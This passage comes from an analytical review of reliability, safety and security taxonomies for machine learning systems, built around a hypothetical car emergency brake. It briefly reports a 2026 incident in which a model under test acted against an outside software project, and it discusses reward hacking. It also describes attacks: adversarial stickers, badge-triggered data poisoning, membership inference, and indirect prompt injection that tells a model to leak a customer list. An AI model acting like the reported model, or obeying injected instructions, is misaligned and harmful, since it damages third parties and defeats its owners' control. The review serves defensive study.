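For the last step, Khlaaf extends operating domains from self-driving cars to AI in general. Aviation authorities similarly approve a particular aircraft design, not flying machines in general. Her domains have five categories: application, users, the route by which harm can occur (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics and assets. Assessors choose an application, then look for hazards in combinations of the other categories. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on data that underrepresent some skin tones is more likely to miss cancer in patients with those skin tones.

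General models are the difficult case because their makers cannot foresee every application. Khlaaf would require a separate assessment for each intended use. Her list of 17 areas of application and 19 protected characteristics gives 323 pairs, without counting differences in users or data. A company that builds a product on such a model can assess fewer uses, since a hospital, for example, knows whether it wants to summarise records or recommend doses. A maker who offers the model to everybody cannot narrow the uses in this way, so it is hard to claim that the model itself is safe, even if many products built on it are.

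A stated domain also protects people only if something keeps the system inside it. If the car maker specifies clear daylight, the car has to detect dusk and either switch off the emergency brake or warn the driver.

### What practitioners thought

Rismani and colleagues viewed both FMEA and STPA more favourably. In the summer of 2022 they interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked about current practice, then took around five minutes to introduce each method with an example from outside machine learning (a car tyre for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA). Participants discussed how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed before. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

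The participants described current practice as rather disorganised. They used different definitions of risk, and teams often had stronger incentives to launch products than to fix problems. They agreed that FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure, though one product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Several said that FMEA neglected how people interact with a system, and that STPA covered this better but would need more training and cooperation between teams.

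Participants also found it hard to divide a model into functions, because a large network has no clear internal boundaries. Some suggested analysing the stages of development instead, such as annotation and evaluation. They doubted that either method would work for a model with no defined application. They largely agreed with Khlaaf on both points.

The interviews show that practitioners would welcome such methods, but not that the methods work. The participants were not safety engineers, had only just heard the methods explained, and did not complete an analysis. Most worked for large companies and lived in North America. Rismani and colleagues also mention a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

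Khlaaf objects that FMEA misses the important failures, and first impressions of the method cannot show whether it does. There is little dispute about STPA, which Khlaaf also recommends. A better test would be to give several teams the same detector, have some use FMEA and others STPA, and compare the failures they list with those that later occur on the road. Rismani and colleagues point out that neither method can settle whether a technology should exist at all, and give the example of software that classifies people by gender.

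## Security of learned components

Unlike the safety analysis of the emergency brake, a security analysis assumes that somebody is trying to make the system fail. The detector may mistake only one in 20,000 of the objects it encounters by chance for a pedestrian, but an attacker who learns what such an object looks like can place copies of it on many roads. The main security categories date from when programs were written by hand. Those that describe damage suit learned components fairly well, but those that describe mistakes are harder to apply.

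### One ordinary flaw in four schemes

An ordinary coding mistake could let the false update from Zhao's example into the imaginary car. Suppose each update arrives over the mobile network with a digital signature, a code that only the car maker can produce. A program in the car checks the signature, but its programmer forgot to make the installation depend on the result. An attacker can therefore install a false update that sets the braking threshold so high that the car never brakes for anyone. Four widely used schemes would classify this flaw as follows:

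| Scheme | What it describes | The update flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | the property that the attacker violates | integrity |
| STRIDE | the type of threat | tampering |
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | the kind of mistake | CWE-347, improper verification of a cryptographic signature |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | severity from 0 to 10 | 7.5 (high) |

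STRIDE stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999. Designers consider each threat for each part of a system. The false update is also spoofing, because the attacker pretends to be the car maker, but this overlap does little harm in a list meant to remind designers of possible threats.

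MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains CWE, a public list of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. A related list, CVE, has a numbered record for each flaw reported in a particular product, so many CVE records can share one CWE entry.

For CVSS, an evaluator answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a weight. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

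$$\text{impact} = 6.42 \times \big(1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big)$$

$$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored as 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four weights depend on where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs and whether a user must take some action. The update flaw causes a high loss of integrity, which gives an impact of about 3.6. An attacker can exploit it easily from anywhere, which adds about 3.9.

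Evaluators can agree on these facts and still give different scores. One might argue that a brake that never brakes is also unavailable, and so rate the availability loss as high too, which would raise the score to 9.1 (critical). If the attacker had to plug a cable into the car, the original score would fall to 4.6 (medium).

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated some CVSS metrics inconsistently, even for very common types of vulnerability. When 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again in a second survey, 68% gave different severity ratings. Differences in expertise cannot explain this, because these people disagreed with their own earlier answers. The percentage does not show how far the scores moved, though, and a change from 6.9 to 7.0 is enough to turn a medium rating into a high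 one.

Khlaaf also calls such scores subjective and notes that CVSS rates individual vulnerabilities and does not model threats to a whole design. More important for the car maker, the base score does not account for injuries, so a flaw that let someone alter a restaurant's online menu could also get 7.5. Version 4, from 2023, lets evaluators record effects on safety, but only outside the base score.

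### What attacks on learned components achieve

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks that exploit how AI systems learn from data. The taxonomy does not cover attacks such as the false update, which are left to the older schemes. For systems that classify or predict, the attacker's objective is to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth objective, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system.

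| What the attacker achieves | NIST objective | Closest STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker makes the detector take a traffic cone for a pedestrian | integrity | spoofing |
| Altered training images teach the detector to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge | integrity | tampering |
| Someone works out whose photographs are in the training data | privacy | information disclosure |
| A specially made image takes the detector several seconds to process | availability | denial of service |
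| A user gets a chatbot to explain how to steal a car, against its owner's rules | misuse | elevation of privilege |

To find a sticker that works, an attacker can turn training around. During training, the developers keep the images fixed and search for parameters that reduce the penalty $L$. An attacker with a copy of the detector keeps the parameters fixed and searches for a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that increases the penalty:

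$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Because every car carries a copy of the detector, the attacker could buy one car and do the search at home. The sticker could then fool any car whose detector has the same parameters.

The sticker changes nothing in the car, so it arguably does not violate integrity as Avižienis and colleagues define it. Vassilev and colleagues apply integrity to learned components by defining it more broadly, to cover any deliberate interference that makes a system work against its intended objectives.

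Poisoning, the corruption of training data, does alter the system, although it happens before the car leaves the factory. In the badge example, the attacker adds training images in which people wearing the badge have no box around them. The detector learns to miss these people but works normally for everyone else, so ordinary tests do not reveal the problem. An attacker who adds enough bad images of every kind can make the detector useless, which is an attack on availability.

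Vassilev and colleagues describe real attacks on systems that kept learning from what people sent them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter. The detector's fixed parameters protect it from this kind of attack, but not from bad images in the original collection. Public image collections are often lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy one of the domains and replace the pictures. If the publisher of the list also provides a cryptographic hash of each file (a short code that changes when the file does), the car maker can detect the replacement. This ordinary security measure works here unchanged, but it cannot detect images that were bad from the start.

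Confidentiality needs the least adjustment for machine learning, but a model can leak information through answers that anyone may request. A model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is usually lower on examples it was trained on. An attacker who has someone's record can calculate the loss on it and guess that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. If the data came from a study of people with a rare disease, a correct guess reveals that the person has the disease.

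Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a privacy setting. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 2.7. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the 2020 US census release used $\varepsilon = 19.61$, which allows a factor of over 300 million. Actual protection can be much better than this worst case, so they recommend that developers also measure it by attacking their own models. Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from copying the model, and copying it can be the first step towards finding a sticker that works.

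Attackers can hide instructions in text to pursue different objectives. Suppose the car maker uses a language model to sort emailed complaints and look up the customers who sent them. An attacker might hide text in an email instructing the model to send the customer list to an outside address, close every complaint about brakes, or translate each message into 50 languages before dealing with it. These attacks violate privacy, integrity and availability respectively. Vassilev and colleagues call the method indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls only something the model reads. If the car maker classified an attack by method alone, it would not know whether to warn its customers or reopen the complaints.

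The 2004 taxonomy could already cover misuse, because explaining how to steal a car is not an authorised use of the chatbot. A separate misuse category is still useful because the victim is usually someone other than the system's owner. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) mentions loss of life as a possible impact of an attack, but its scores measure how well an organisation protects its own assets, so they could easily leave out the driver who crashes because of a sticker on a cone.

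MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is instead organized by the steps of an attack. Its tactics are the attacker's goals at each step, such as initial access, and its techniques are ways to achieve them. Gurple's *Prompt Injection*, a comparison of security schemes, places prompt injection under the ATLAS tactic of execution and links it to six CWE entries. ATLAS is probably the best of these schemes for reconstructing an attack, while NIST's objectives are better for identifying what a company could lose.

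### Vulnerability without a coding mistake

Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. They call its prior presence necessary for such harm in one passage, but only usually necessary in another. The false update fits this definition easily because the installation code ignores the result of the signature check. The sticker is also an external fault, but the detector's code may contain no mistake.

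MITRE's *CWE-1039*, added in 2018, covers products that use machine learning to recognise images, sounds or other complex inputs but do not properly handle inputs that someone has made to mislead them. One of its examples is an altered road sign that a self-driving car misreads. MITRE attributes the weakness to choices made during optimisation, and mentions inadequate training data and testing as ways of introducing it. It advises users of the entry to look for "the original mistake".

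The sticker attack may not depend on any mistake in development. The car maker could follow every accepted practice, and its detector would probably still misread some specially made images. It seems better to treat the learned behaviour itself as the weakness. The 2004 taxonomy can accommodate this, since Avižienis and colleagues compare an attack on a computer to a physical disturbance that exploits a lack of shielding. An unshielded computer may work as its designers intended until it is near a strong source of radiation. Their taxonomy also accepts that a vulnerability can result from a deliberate choice to save money or make a system easier to use.

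As with faults, this view can make every learned component count as vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. A report that a particular sticker makes the car brake for a cone in 80 of 100 approaches in daylight is much more useful than this general result, because the car maker can reproduce the attack and measure whether a change helps. A vulnerability in a learned component can therefore be a repeatable way of getting a harmful answer, whereas in handwritten code it is usually a mistake in a particular place.

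Few public vulnerability records use MITRE's entry for misleading inputs. cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039* lists three. One, which OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* rates as medium severity, is a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that lets an attacker at the computer pass as someone else. Another has a critical score of 9.3, but it concerns a user who could list other people's login details, which seems unrelated to misleading inputs. By comparison, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 vulnerabilities under the entry for prompt injection. These low numbers are poor evidence that attacks are rare, because CVE records suit flaws in products with version numbers, and researchers who fool an experimental detector generally have no such product to report.

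In September 2025, MITRE added a CWE entry for insecure settings in generative models, which is closer to an ordinary configuration mistake. Version 4.20 of CWE, from April 2026, has a category called *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, which includes the entry for misleading inputs. A companion category, *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, covers mistakes also common elsewhere. The division is sensible because a team that concentrates on misleading inputs such as stickers could easily forget to check its update program. According to its *News & Events* (2026), MITRE released version 5.0 in October 2026, which changes how entries record technical details and relationships.

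### What a patch can be

The car maker can fix its update program by adding one line of code that stops the installation when the signature is invalid, but there is no similar one-line fix for the sticker attack.

One option is adversarial training, in which the developers search for misleading changes and train the detector to resist them:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

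For each image, the inner search looks for the most damaging change within the limit $\varepsilon$. The outer search then adjusts the parameters to reduce the resulting penalty. But a large sticker may change the image by more than $\varepsilon$, and even within the limit, the inner search may not find the most damaging change. Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences often look powerful when researchers propose them but then fail against new attacks. They recommend that researchers try to break their own defences.

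Unlike a patch to the signature check, the repair can also make the detector worse at its ordinary work, because making a model more robust to attacks often makes it less accurate. Suppose stickers cause one collision a year, and adversarial training would prevent it but raise the miss rate for pedestrians from 1% to 3%. If there are 100 emergencies a year in which the driver fails to brake, the cars would hit two more pedestrians each year. The car maker should then reject this patch, at least until attacks become more common.

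Changing the code around the detector may work better. For example, the car maker could add a heat sensor to confirm pedestrians, since a cone with a sticker does not give off body heat. The detector would remain vulnerable, but the attack would have little effect. MITRE similarly suggests fallback software or human intervention when a model's confidence is unusual, though a driver would not have time to prevent needless braking.

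A patch for a learned component is therefore a change that makes known attacks less successful or less harmful, so "patched" is a weaker claim about a learned component than about the update program.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into an SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database run it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so that the database treats the surname as data, whatever it contains.

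Prompt injection exploits the way a language model receives instructions and data together. Vassilev and colleagues call this flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. MITRE classes prompt injection (*CWE-1427*) as a form of command injection but notes that attacks through third-party content may have a different root cause.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, the model has no built-in way to treat that instruction as data. Developers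 can mark outside text or train models to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Both sides agree about the cause and disagree mainly about the remedy. The old remedy works in one of MITRE's examples, where a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after one of the numbers. The programmer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. MITRE also rates cleaning up user input as highly effective in general, which seems too optimistic. The car maker needs a language model because complaint emails are free text, which can't be restricted to such a strict format. David C points out that attackers can rephrase an instruction in free text in infinitely many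 ways.

This matters because attackers can keep trying. If a filter misses one malicious email in 1,000, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ emails gets through is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The chance that at least one email succeeds is 63% for 1,000 emails and over 99% for 5,000. If the car maker notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender after ten, the chance falls to 1%. David C recommends such monitoring, since attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. Monitoring helps less against an attacker who uses many addresses or practises on another copy of the model.

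David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using special rights they don't have themselves. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable, so the main protection is ordinary code that limits what the model can do. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more rights than that person. Under this rule, the complaint sorter would lose access to the customer list while reading an outsider's email, so a hidden instruction could not make it send the list. The sorter could also no longer look up who had complained, and another program would have to do that. If the remaining risk is too high, David C advises that the task may not suit a language model.

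This seems right for current models, though future ones might have a separate channel for instructions. Some prompt injection flaws also get ordinary patches. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an October 2026 record for GitLab, a software development platform. A logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make it run commands as other users. GitLab fixed this in new versions. The recorded cause lies in how the software assembled the agent's context, so the repair was probably to ordinary code and wouldn't show that the underlying model had become better at telling instructions from data.

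### When the component does the harm

A learned component can also act harmfully itself. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) described how a model under test in July 2026 acted against a real software project outside the test. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

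The right category depends partly on whose system needs protection. If a company's model attacks an outside project, the company has a safety problem because its system is harming its surroundings, while the project's maintainers face an attempted intrusion. If the model deletes its own company's files, the company faces something like an insider threat.

Avižienis and colleagues include "corrupt insiders" among intruders, and they allow intruders to be other systems as well as people. But they define all intruders as malicious. This definition fits a model that follows an attacker's hidden instructions, because the attacker intends harm. It fits poorly when the developers meant no harm and the model damages something while pursuing an ordinary task. To call that model malicious, investigators would need to determine its objectives, which they may be unable to do.

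STRIDE is easier to apply because it does not depend on motive. A model that bypasses its access limits has elevated its privileges, whatever its intent. If it already had the access it needed, the weakness is in the permissions people gave it, which CWE already covers as CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. A company can restrict a model's access, log its actions and keep the ability to stop it without first deciding whether it is malicious.

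Nadella's comparison is therefore a good guide to those controls, but some other protections against insiders work less well on models. The threat of dismissal or prosecution may have no effect on a model. Companies also rely on employees to check each other, for example by requiring two people to approve a large payment. This assumes that the two are unlikely to be dishonest, or to fall for the same trick, at the same time, but two copies of one model could easily approve the same false invoice.

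## Risk taxonomies written for machine learning systems

Reliability, safety and security each cover part of what can go wrong with a learned component, so a single list of risks has to combine all three. Tan and colleagues did this in 2022 with their Machine Learning System Risk framework. It separates first-order risks, which are the ways a learned system can fail through its design or use, from second-order risks, which are the harms that follow when the system interacts with the world.

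### Building the framework

Tan and colleagues started with three effects of algorithms that others had studied: harm to safety, discrimination and damage to the environment. They added risks from software engineering, such as faulty design and loss of privacy. They used the machine learning literature to add categories for training data, algorithms, robustness and emergent behaviour. Finally, they used news reports of incidents and their own professional experience to add categories for application, misapplication and control. They do not describe a systematic search or a test of whether two people would put the same risk in the same category.

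Many of these categories are older than machine learning. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces Neumann's 1994 list of computer risks, which already includes mistakes in requirements, design flaws, program bugs, mistakes in operation and wilful misuse. In the following tables, "inherited" means an older scheme has a category with much the same meaning, "redefined" means an old category has to cover more, and "new" means there is no clear predecessor.

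| First-order risk | What can go wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Application | the intended use can do harm, as when a program's essay grades decide who gets into university | redefined: includes whether people can opt out |
| Misapplication | people use a working system for something its makers did not intend | inherited |
| Algorithm | the model or training method does not suit the task | redefined: includes how the system learns |
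| Training and validation data | the data are biased, mislabelled or unlike actual use | new |
| Robustness | the system fails on noisy, invalid or unfamiliar inputs | redefined: includes inputs unlike the training data |
| Design | developers frame the problem badly or specify too little | redefined: includes the choice of what to predict |
| Implementation | the code or an outside library contains bugs | inherited |
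| Control | people cannot stop or override the system in time | inherited from safety engineering |
| Emergent behaviour | the system acquires new behaviour after deployment | new |

| Second-order risk | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | physical or psychological injury | redefined: includes distress among people who label violent images |
| Discrimination | worse performance for some groups, or stereotyped output | new |
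| Security | loss from deliberate subversion | redefined: includes poisoned data and stolen models |
| Privacy | leakage of personal information | redefined: a model can reveal its training data |
| Environmental | damage to the natural environment | redefined: includes the energy used in training |
| Organisational | financial loss or a damaged reputation | inherited |
| Other ethical risks | psychological manipulation, for example | new |

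This gives four inherited categories, eight redefined ones and four new ones, though some could be classified differently. Control, for example, covers emergency stop buttons, which are much older than machine learning, but Tan and colleagues also include how easily a supervisor can notice that a system needs stopping. Noticing this is harder when the model is opaque, so control could count as redefined.

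Each first-order risk has between two and ten factors that raise or lower it, 35 in all. One factor in application risk, which has no equivalent in the SEI questionnaire, is whether people can avoid the system. A bank customer may be able to ask for a human instead of a chatbot, but a pedestrian cannot avoid cars with the hypothetical emergency brake.

Tan and colleagues say that distinguishing first-order from second-order risks lets practitioners safely ignore a second-order risk if their system is not vulnerable to the first-order risks behind it. This is difficult in practice because their summary links application and design to every second-order risk it includes, and every system has both. A team could argue that a link is weak in its own case, but it would need an estimate to support that, and Tan and colleagues left assessing the risks to future work.

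### Two paths from cause to harm

In this framework, the car maker's shortage of night images is a data risk, because the images do not match the conditions in which people drive. It produces a robustness risk, because the detector misses people in dark clothes. When it misses a woman in the road and the car hits her, the harm falls under safety. If customers then stop buying the car, the car maker also suffers an organisational loss. A shortage of wheelchair users in the images could likewise lead to discrimination.

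Tracing the path gives the developers several places to intervene. They can collect more night images or restrict the emergency brake to daylight. But the first step could belong in a different category. If the specification never mentioned darkness, the omission is a design risk, and Tan and colleagues give unspecified weather conditions as an example of one. The variety of operating conditions is also a factor in both application risk and robustness risk. Two analysts could therefore report different numbers of risks in each category, even if both recommended collecting night images.

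A real estate company lost over $420 million on automated house purchases based on inaccurate price forecasts. Tan and colleagues discuss the case under control, even though the forecasts look like a failure of robustness, because the system could continue buying houses when its forecasts were bad. The organisational loss was roughly $70,000 per house. At that rate, stopping the purchases after 500 houses would have limited the loss to about $35 million, even with the same forecasts.

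A competitor that used human supervision suffered relatively little harm. This is only one comparison, and the companies may have differed in other ways, such as how many houses they bought. Tan and colleagues also warn that sharing control between people and a machine can make it harder to tell who is responsible as a situation unfolds. Still, supervision seems much more promising for buying houses than for emergency braking, because a supervisor has days or weeks to notice that prices have changed, while a driver has a few seconds to react.

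### Does fixing the system prevent the harm?

Tan and colleagues argue that second-order risks are often symptoms of problems in design and development, so fixing the first-order risks will "naturally mitigate" them. This is true of the missing night images. The argument is less convincing when a system does harm while meeting its specification, a possibility that Khlaaf stresses. If the police use face recognition to track peaceful protesters, for example, better training data would increase the harm by making the system more accurate.

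The framework can classify this case as application risk, which includes uses that increase an organisation's power over the public. Fixing the first-order risk would then mean changing or abandoning the use. But on that reading, the claim means little more than that removing the cause of a harm stops the harm. The reading also fits badly with the description of first-order risks as ways a system can fail, because the cameras have not failed.

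One of Tan and colleagues' own environmental examples also counts against the claim. People who now take public transport may switch to private autonomous cars, which would put more vehicles on the road. Suppose each car emits 20% less per kilometre, but people drive 50% further in total:

$$0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$$

Emissions rise by 20%, and a more reliable driving system might attract even more passengers.

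Fixing a risk can also cause harm. A company that wants better data for a content moderation system may hire people to label violent images, and Tan and colleagues note that prolonged exposure to such images causes psychological harm. Filtering offensive words out of training text can also remove harmless writing in minority dialects. It seems right to claim only that fixing a first-order risk reduces the harm that passes through it, as long as the fix does not do more damage elsewhere.

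### Robustness, security and intent

Tan and colleagues mention inputs designed to mislead a model under both robustness and security. This is consistent within their framework because the model's weakness is a robustness risk and the resulting loss is a security risk. Raza and colleagues instead put ordinary disturbances under robustness and attacks under safety, which in their framework includes security and privacy.

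Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, divide failures by intent. Their taxonomy, which comes from Microsoft and Harvard University, has 11 intentional failures that attackers cause and six unintentional ones:

- reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing what its developers wanted
- side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase while moving a box
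- distribution shift
- natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that the system gets wrong
- common corruptions, such as noisy or tilted images
- incomplete testing

A sticker that makes a detector mistake a traffic cone for a pedestrian causes an intentional failure, while a patch of mud with the same effect causes an unintentional one. The detector has the same weakness in both cases, and one repair might help with both. The probabilities are very different, though, because an operational profile can cover mud that lands there by chance but not a pattern an attacker chooses. A team can therefore separate robustness from security when it estimates risks, but often cannot when it repairs the component.

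Making a model robust to noisy inputs would not prevent some other attacks. Kumar and colleagues describe researchers who copied a credit-risk model in less than ten minutes by sending it 1,150 legitimate queries. Seven of the 11 intentional failures break no traditional access rule, so a security team that looks only for unauthorised access could overlook most of the 11. This supports having a separate list for machine learning.

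Kumar and colleagues revised the taxonomy after feedback from teams at Microsoft and 23 external partners. They noticed that software developers and lawyers often treated machine learning failures as familiar attacks, such as data theft. Microsoft then changed its development process so that engineers use a threat model based on the taxonomy before deploying a machine learning system. This change is good evidence that people can use the categories, but the paper does not report whether the engineers found more problems than before.

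Their definition of an unintentional failure, a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", is less satisfactory. It fits reward hacking and side effects, but not a detector that misreads a noisy image, whose output is wrong, or incomplete testing, which is a mistake by the developers. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) handles testing better, grouping inadequate testing with coding errors and ambiguous requirements as faults that can occur in any software. It treats reward hacking and distribution shift as additional failures of machine learning.

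### Behaviour acquired in training

Tan and colleagues use "emergent behaviour" only for behaviour that a system acquires after deployment, either by continuing to learn or by interacting with other systems. For example, traffic that consists mainly of autonomous cars might form patterns that nobody designed. Tan and colleagues put systems that developers repeatedly retrain in the same group as systems trained on fixed data. If the car maker retrains its detector on images of cyclists and the detector starts missing children, they would therefore not count this as emergent behaviour. The same applies to the conduct of the model that attacked an outside software project during a UK test in July 2026, if the model acquired that conduct in training.

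When developers know the cause, they can usually find another category. Suppose the car maker trains a braking system by trial and error in a simulator. The car maker rewards the system for avoiding pedestrians but sets no penalty for being hit from behind, so the system learns to brake for everything. This is reward hacking in Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy. Tan and colleagues would call it a design risk, because the developers chose a poor measure of what they wanted.

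Suppose the reward is sensible, but the simulated pedestrians appear only at crossings. The system learns to brake at crossings and ignores people elsewhere, which is a data risk. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar failure in an experiment where two learned agents avoided lava in a simulation, then failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.

However, developers often see a behaviour long before they know its cause, and the framework has no category for it in the meantime. One solution would be to extend the category of emergent behaviour to anything unintended that a system acquires in training, and to record the cause separately once developers find it. The category would have to exclude behaviour that developers can already explain, or it would contain nearly every mistake a learned component makes.

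### Qualities instead of risks

The standard ISO/IEC 25010 approaches software from the opposite direction. It lists qualities that a product should have, such as functional suitability, reliability and security, and divides them into sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC (2023) published an extension for AI, ISO/IEC 25059, which adds five sub-characteristics to the model of product quality:

- user controllability
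- functional adaptability
- robustness
- transparency
- intervenability

It also adds the mitigation of societal and ethical risks to a separate model of quality in use.

The extension also modifies functional correctness. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary of the standard, quotes the reason: AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". It adds that developers therefore need to measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully. Under this approach, a detector that misses some pedestrians can still be a good product if its developers know how often it misses them and the rate is acceptable.

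One quality that ISO/IEC 25059 adds is functional adaptability, the degree to which a system can accurately learn from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use this in later predictions. Tan and colleagues see this ability as a danger. A detector that learned about electric scooters while in use would be more adaptable, but it could also learn something harmful. A car maker that fixes the detector's parameters gives up some adaptability to keep its behaviour predictable. ISO/IEC 25059 names the qualities on both sides of this trade-off, but the team still needs a risk assessment to decide between them.

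None of the five additions covers training data, the most obvious gap in the SEI questionnaire. The omission makes sense for a model of the finished product, but the car maker could not use the model alone to find problems in its labelling.

The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059 cites a general quality model that Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024) marks as superseded. ISO has drafted a second edition. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the draft covers AI services as well as systems, and its European comment period ended in February 2026.

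### Taxonomies compiled from other texts

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, instead collects risks that others have already described. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The original search found 17,288 records. The researchers screened 7,945 of them, using software that predicts which records are relevant, and 43 documents qualified. Later recommendations added another 31. The December 2025 revision alone added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

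Slattery and colleagues sort the entries with two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. They built each taxonomy from an existing scheme. They tried to classify a sample of risks with it, revised the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated the process.

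"The AI Risk Repository" attributes 42% of the risks it catalogs to AI systems and 38% to people. It places about 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The average source document covered eight of the repository's 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% of the documents discussed risks from several AI systems interacting.

Like the SEI's percentages, these figures count mentions and do not measure how often the harms occur. The 1,725 entries must also include many repeats, because different documents describe the same risks. The repository is more useful for showing where terms conflict. For example, Slattery and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues for "privacy" in the sense of leakage from training data, and another work for "privacy" in the sense of freedom from government surveillance.

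A single reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team where relevant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would classify risks the same way. Outsiders could choose differently because many risks fit several domains, and the reviewer had to pick the most relevant one.

The subdomains are also too coarse for engineering. Missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly both belong under "lack of capability or robustness", although the car maker's limit on needless braking was 200 times stricter than its limit on missing pedestrians. The repository does clearly cover some behaviour acquired in training, because its subdomain on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones includes reward hacking and other problems that arise during development.

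Schnitzer and colleagues compiled a list of AI risk sources from the EU AI Act. Only 27 of the 87 requirements they extracted directly concern sources of risk specific to AI. Four raters wrote a short label for each risk source they saw, and two researchers merged the 107 labels into 40 sources. Of these, 17 concern data, 13 concern how people and AI systems interact, and ten are technical or concern security.

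Agreement among the four raters, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.69 overall. It was only 0.61 for deciding whether a requirement concerns a risk source specific to AI, the decision the list depends on, and one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.46 on that question. All four raters came from the same institution and had similar backgrounds. They had also practised on 21 of the 87 requirements and discussed their disagreements, so agreement on unfamiliar requirements may be lower still. These figures do not cover the merging of the labels, where the two researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

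The AI Act's requirements on AI risk sources do not explicitly address distribution shift or emergent behaviour. Providers must still consider both, because Article 9 requires them to identify all known and foreseeable risks. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore call their list a minimum and a starting point.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Size | Check on the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | ways to fail and resulting harms | 9 first-order and 7 second-order risks | none reported |
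| Kumar and colleagues | failures, by intent | 11 intentional and 6 unintentional | feedback from users, including 23 external partners |
| Slattery and colleagues | published risks, by cause and domain | 24 subdomains | usually one reviewer, with team discussion |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | risk sources behind legal duties | 40 sources | four raters, kappa 0.61 for the key category |

### Can a list find the harms in a particular system?

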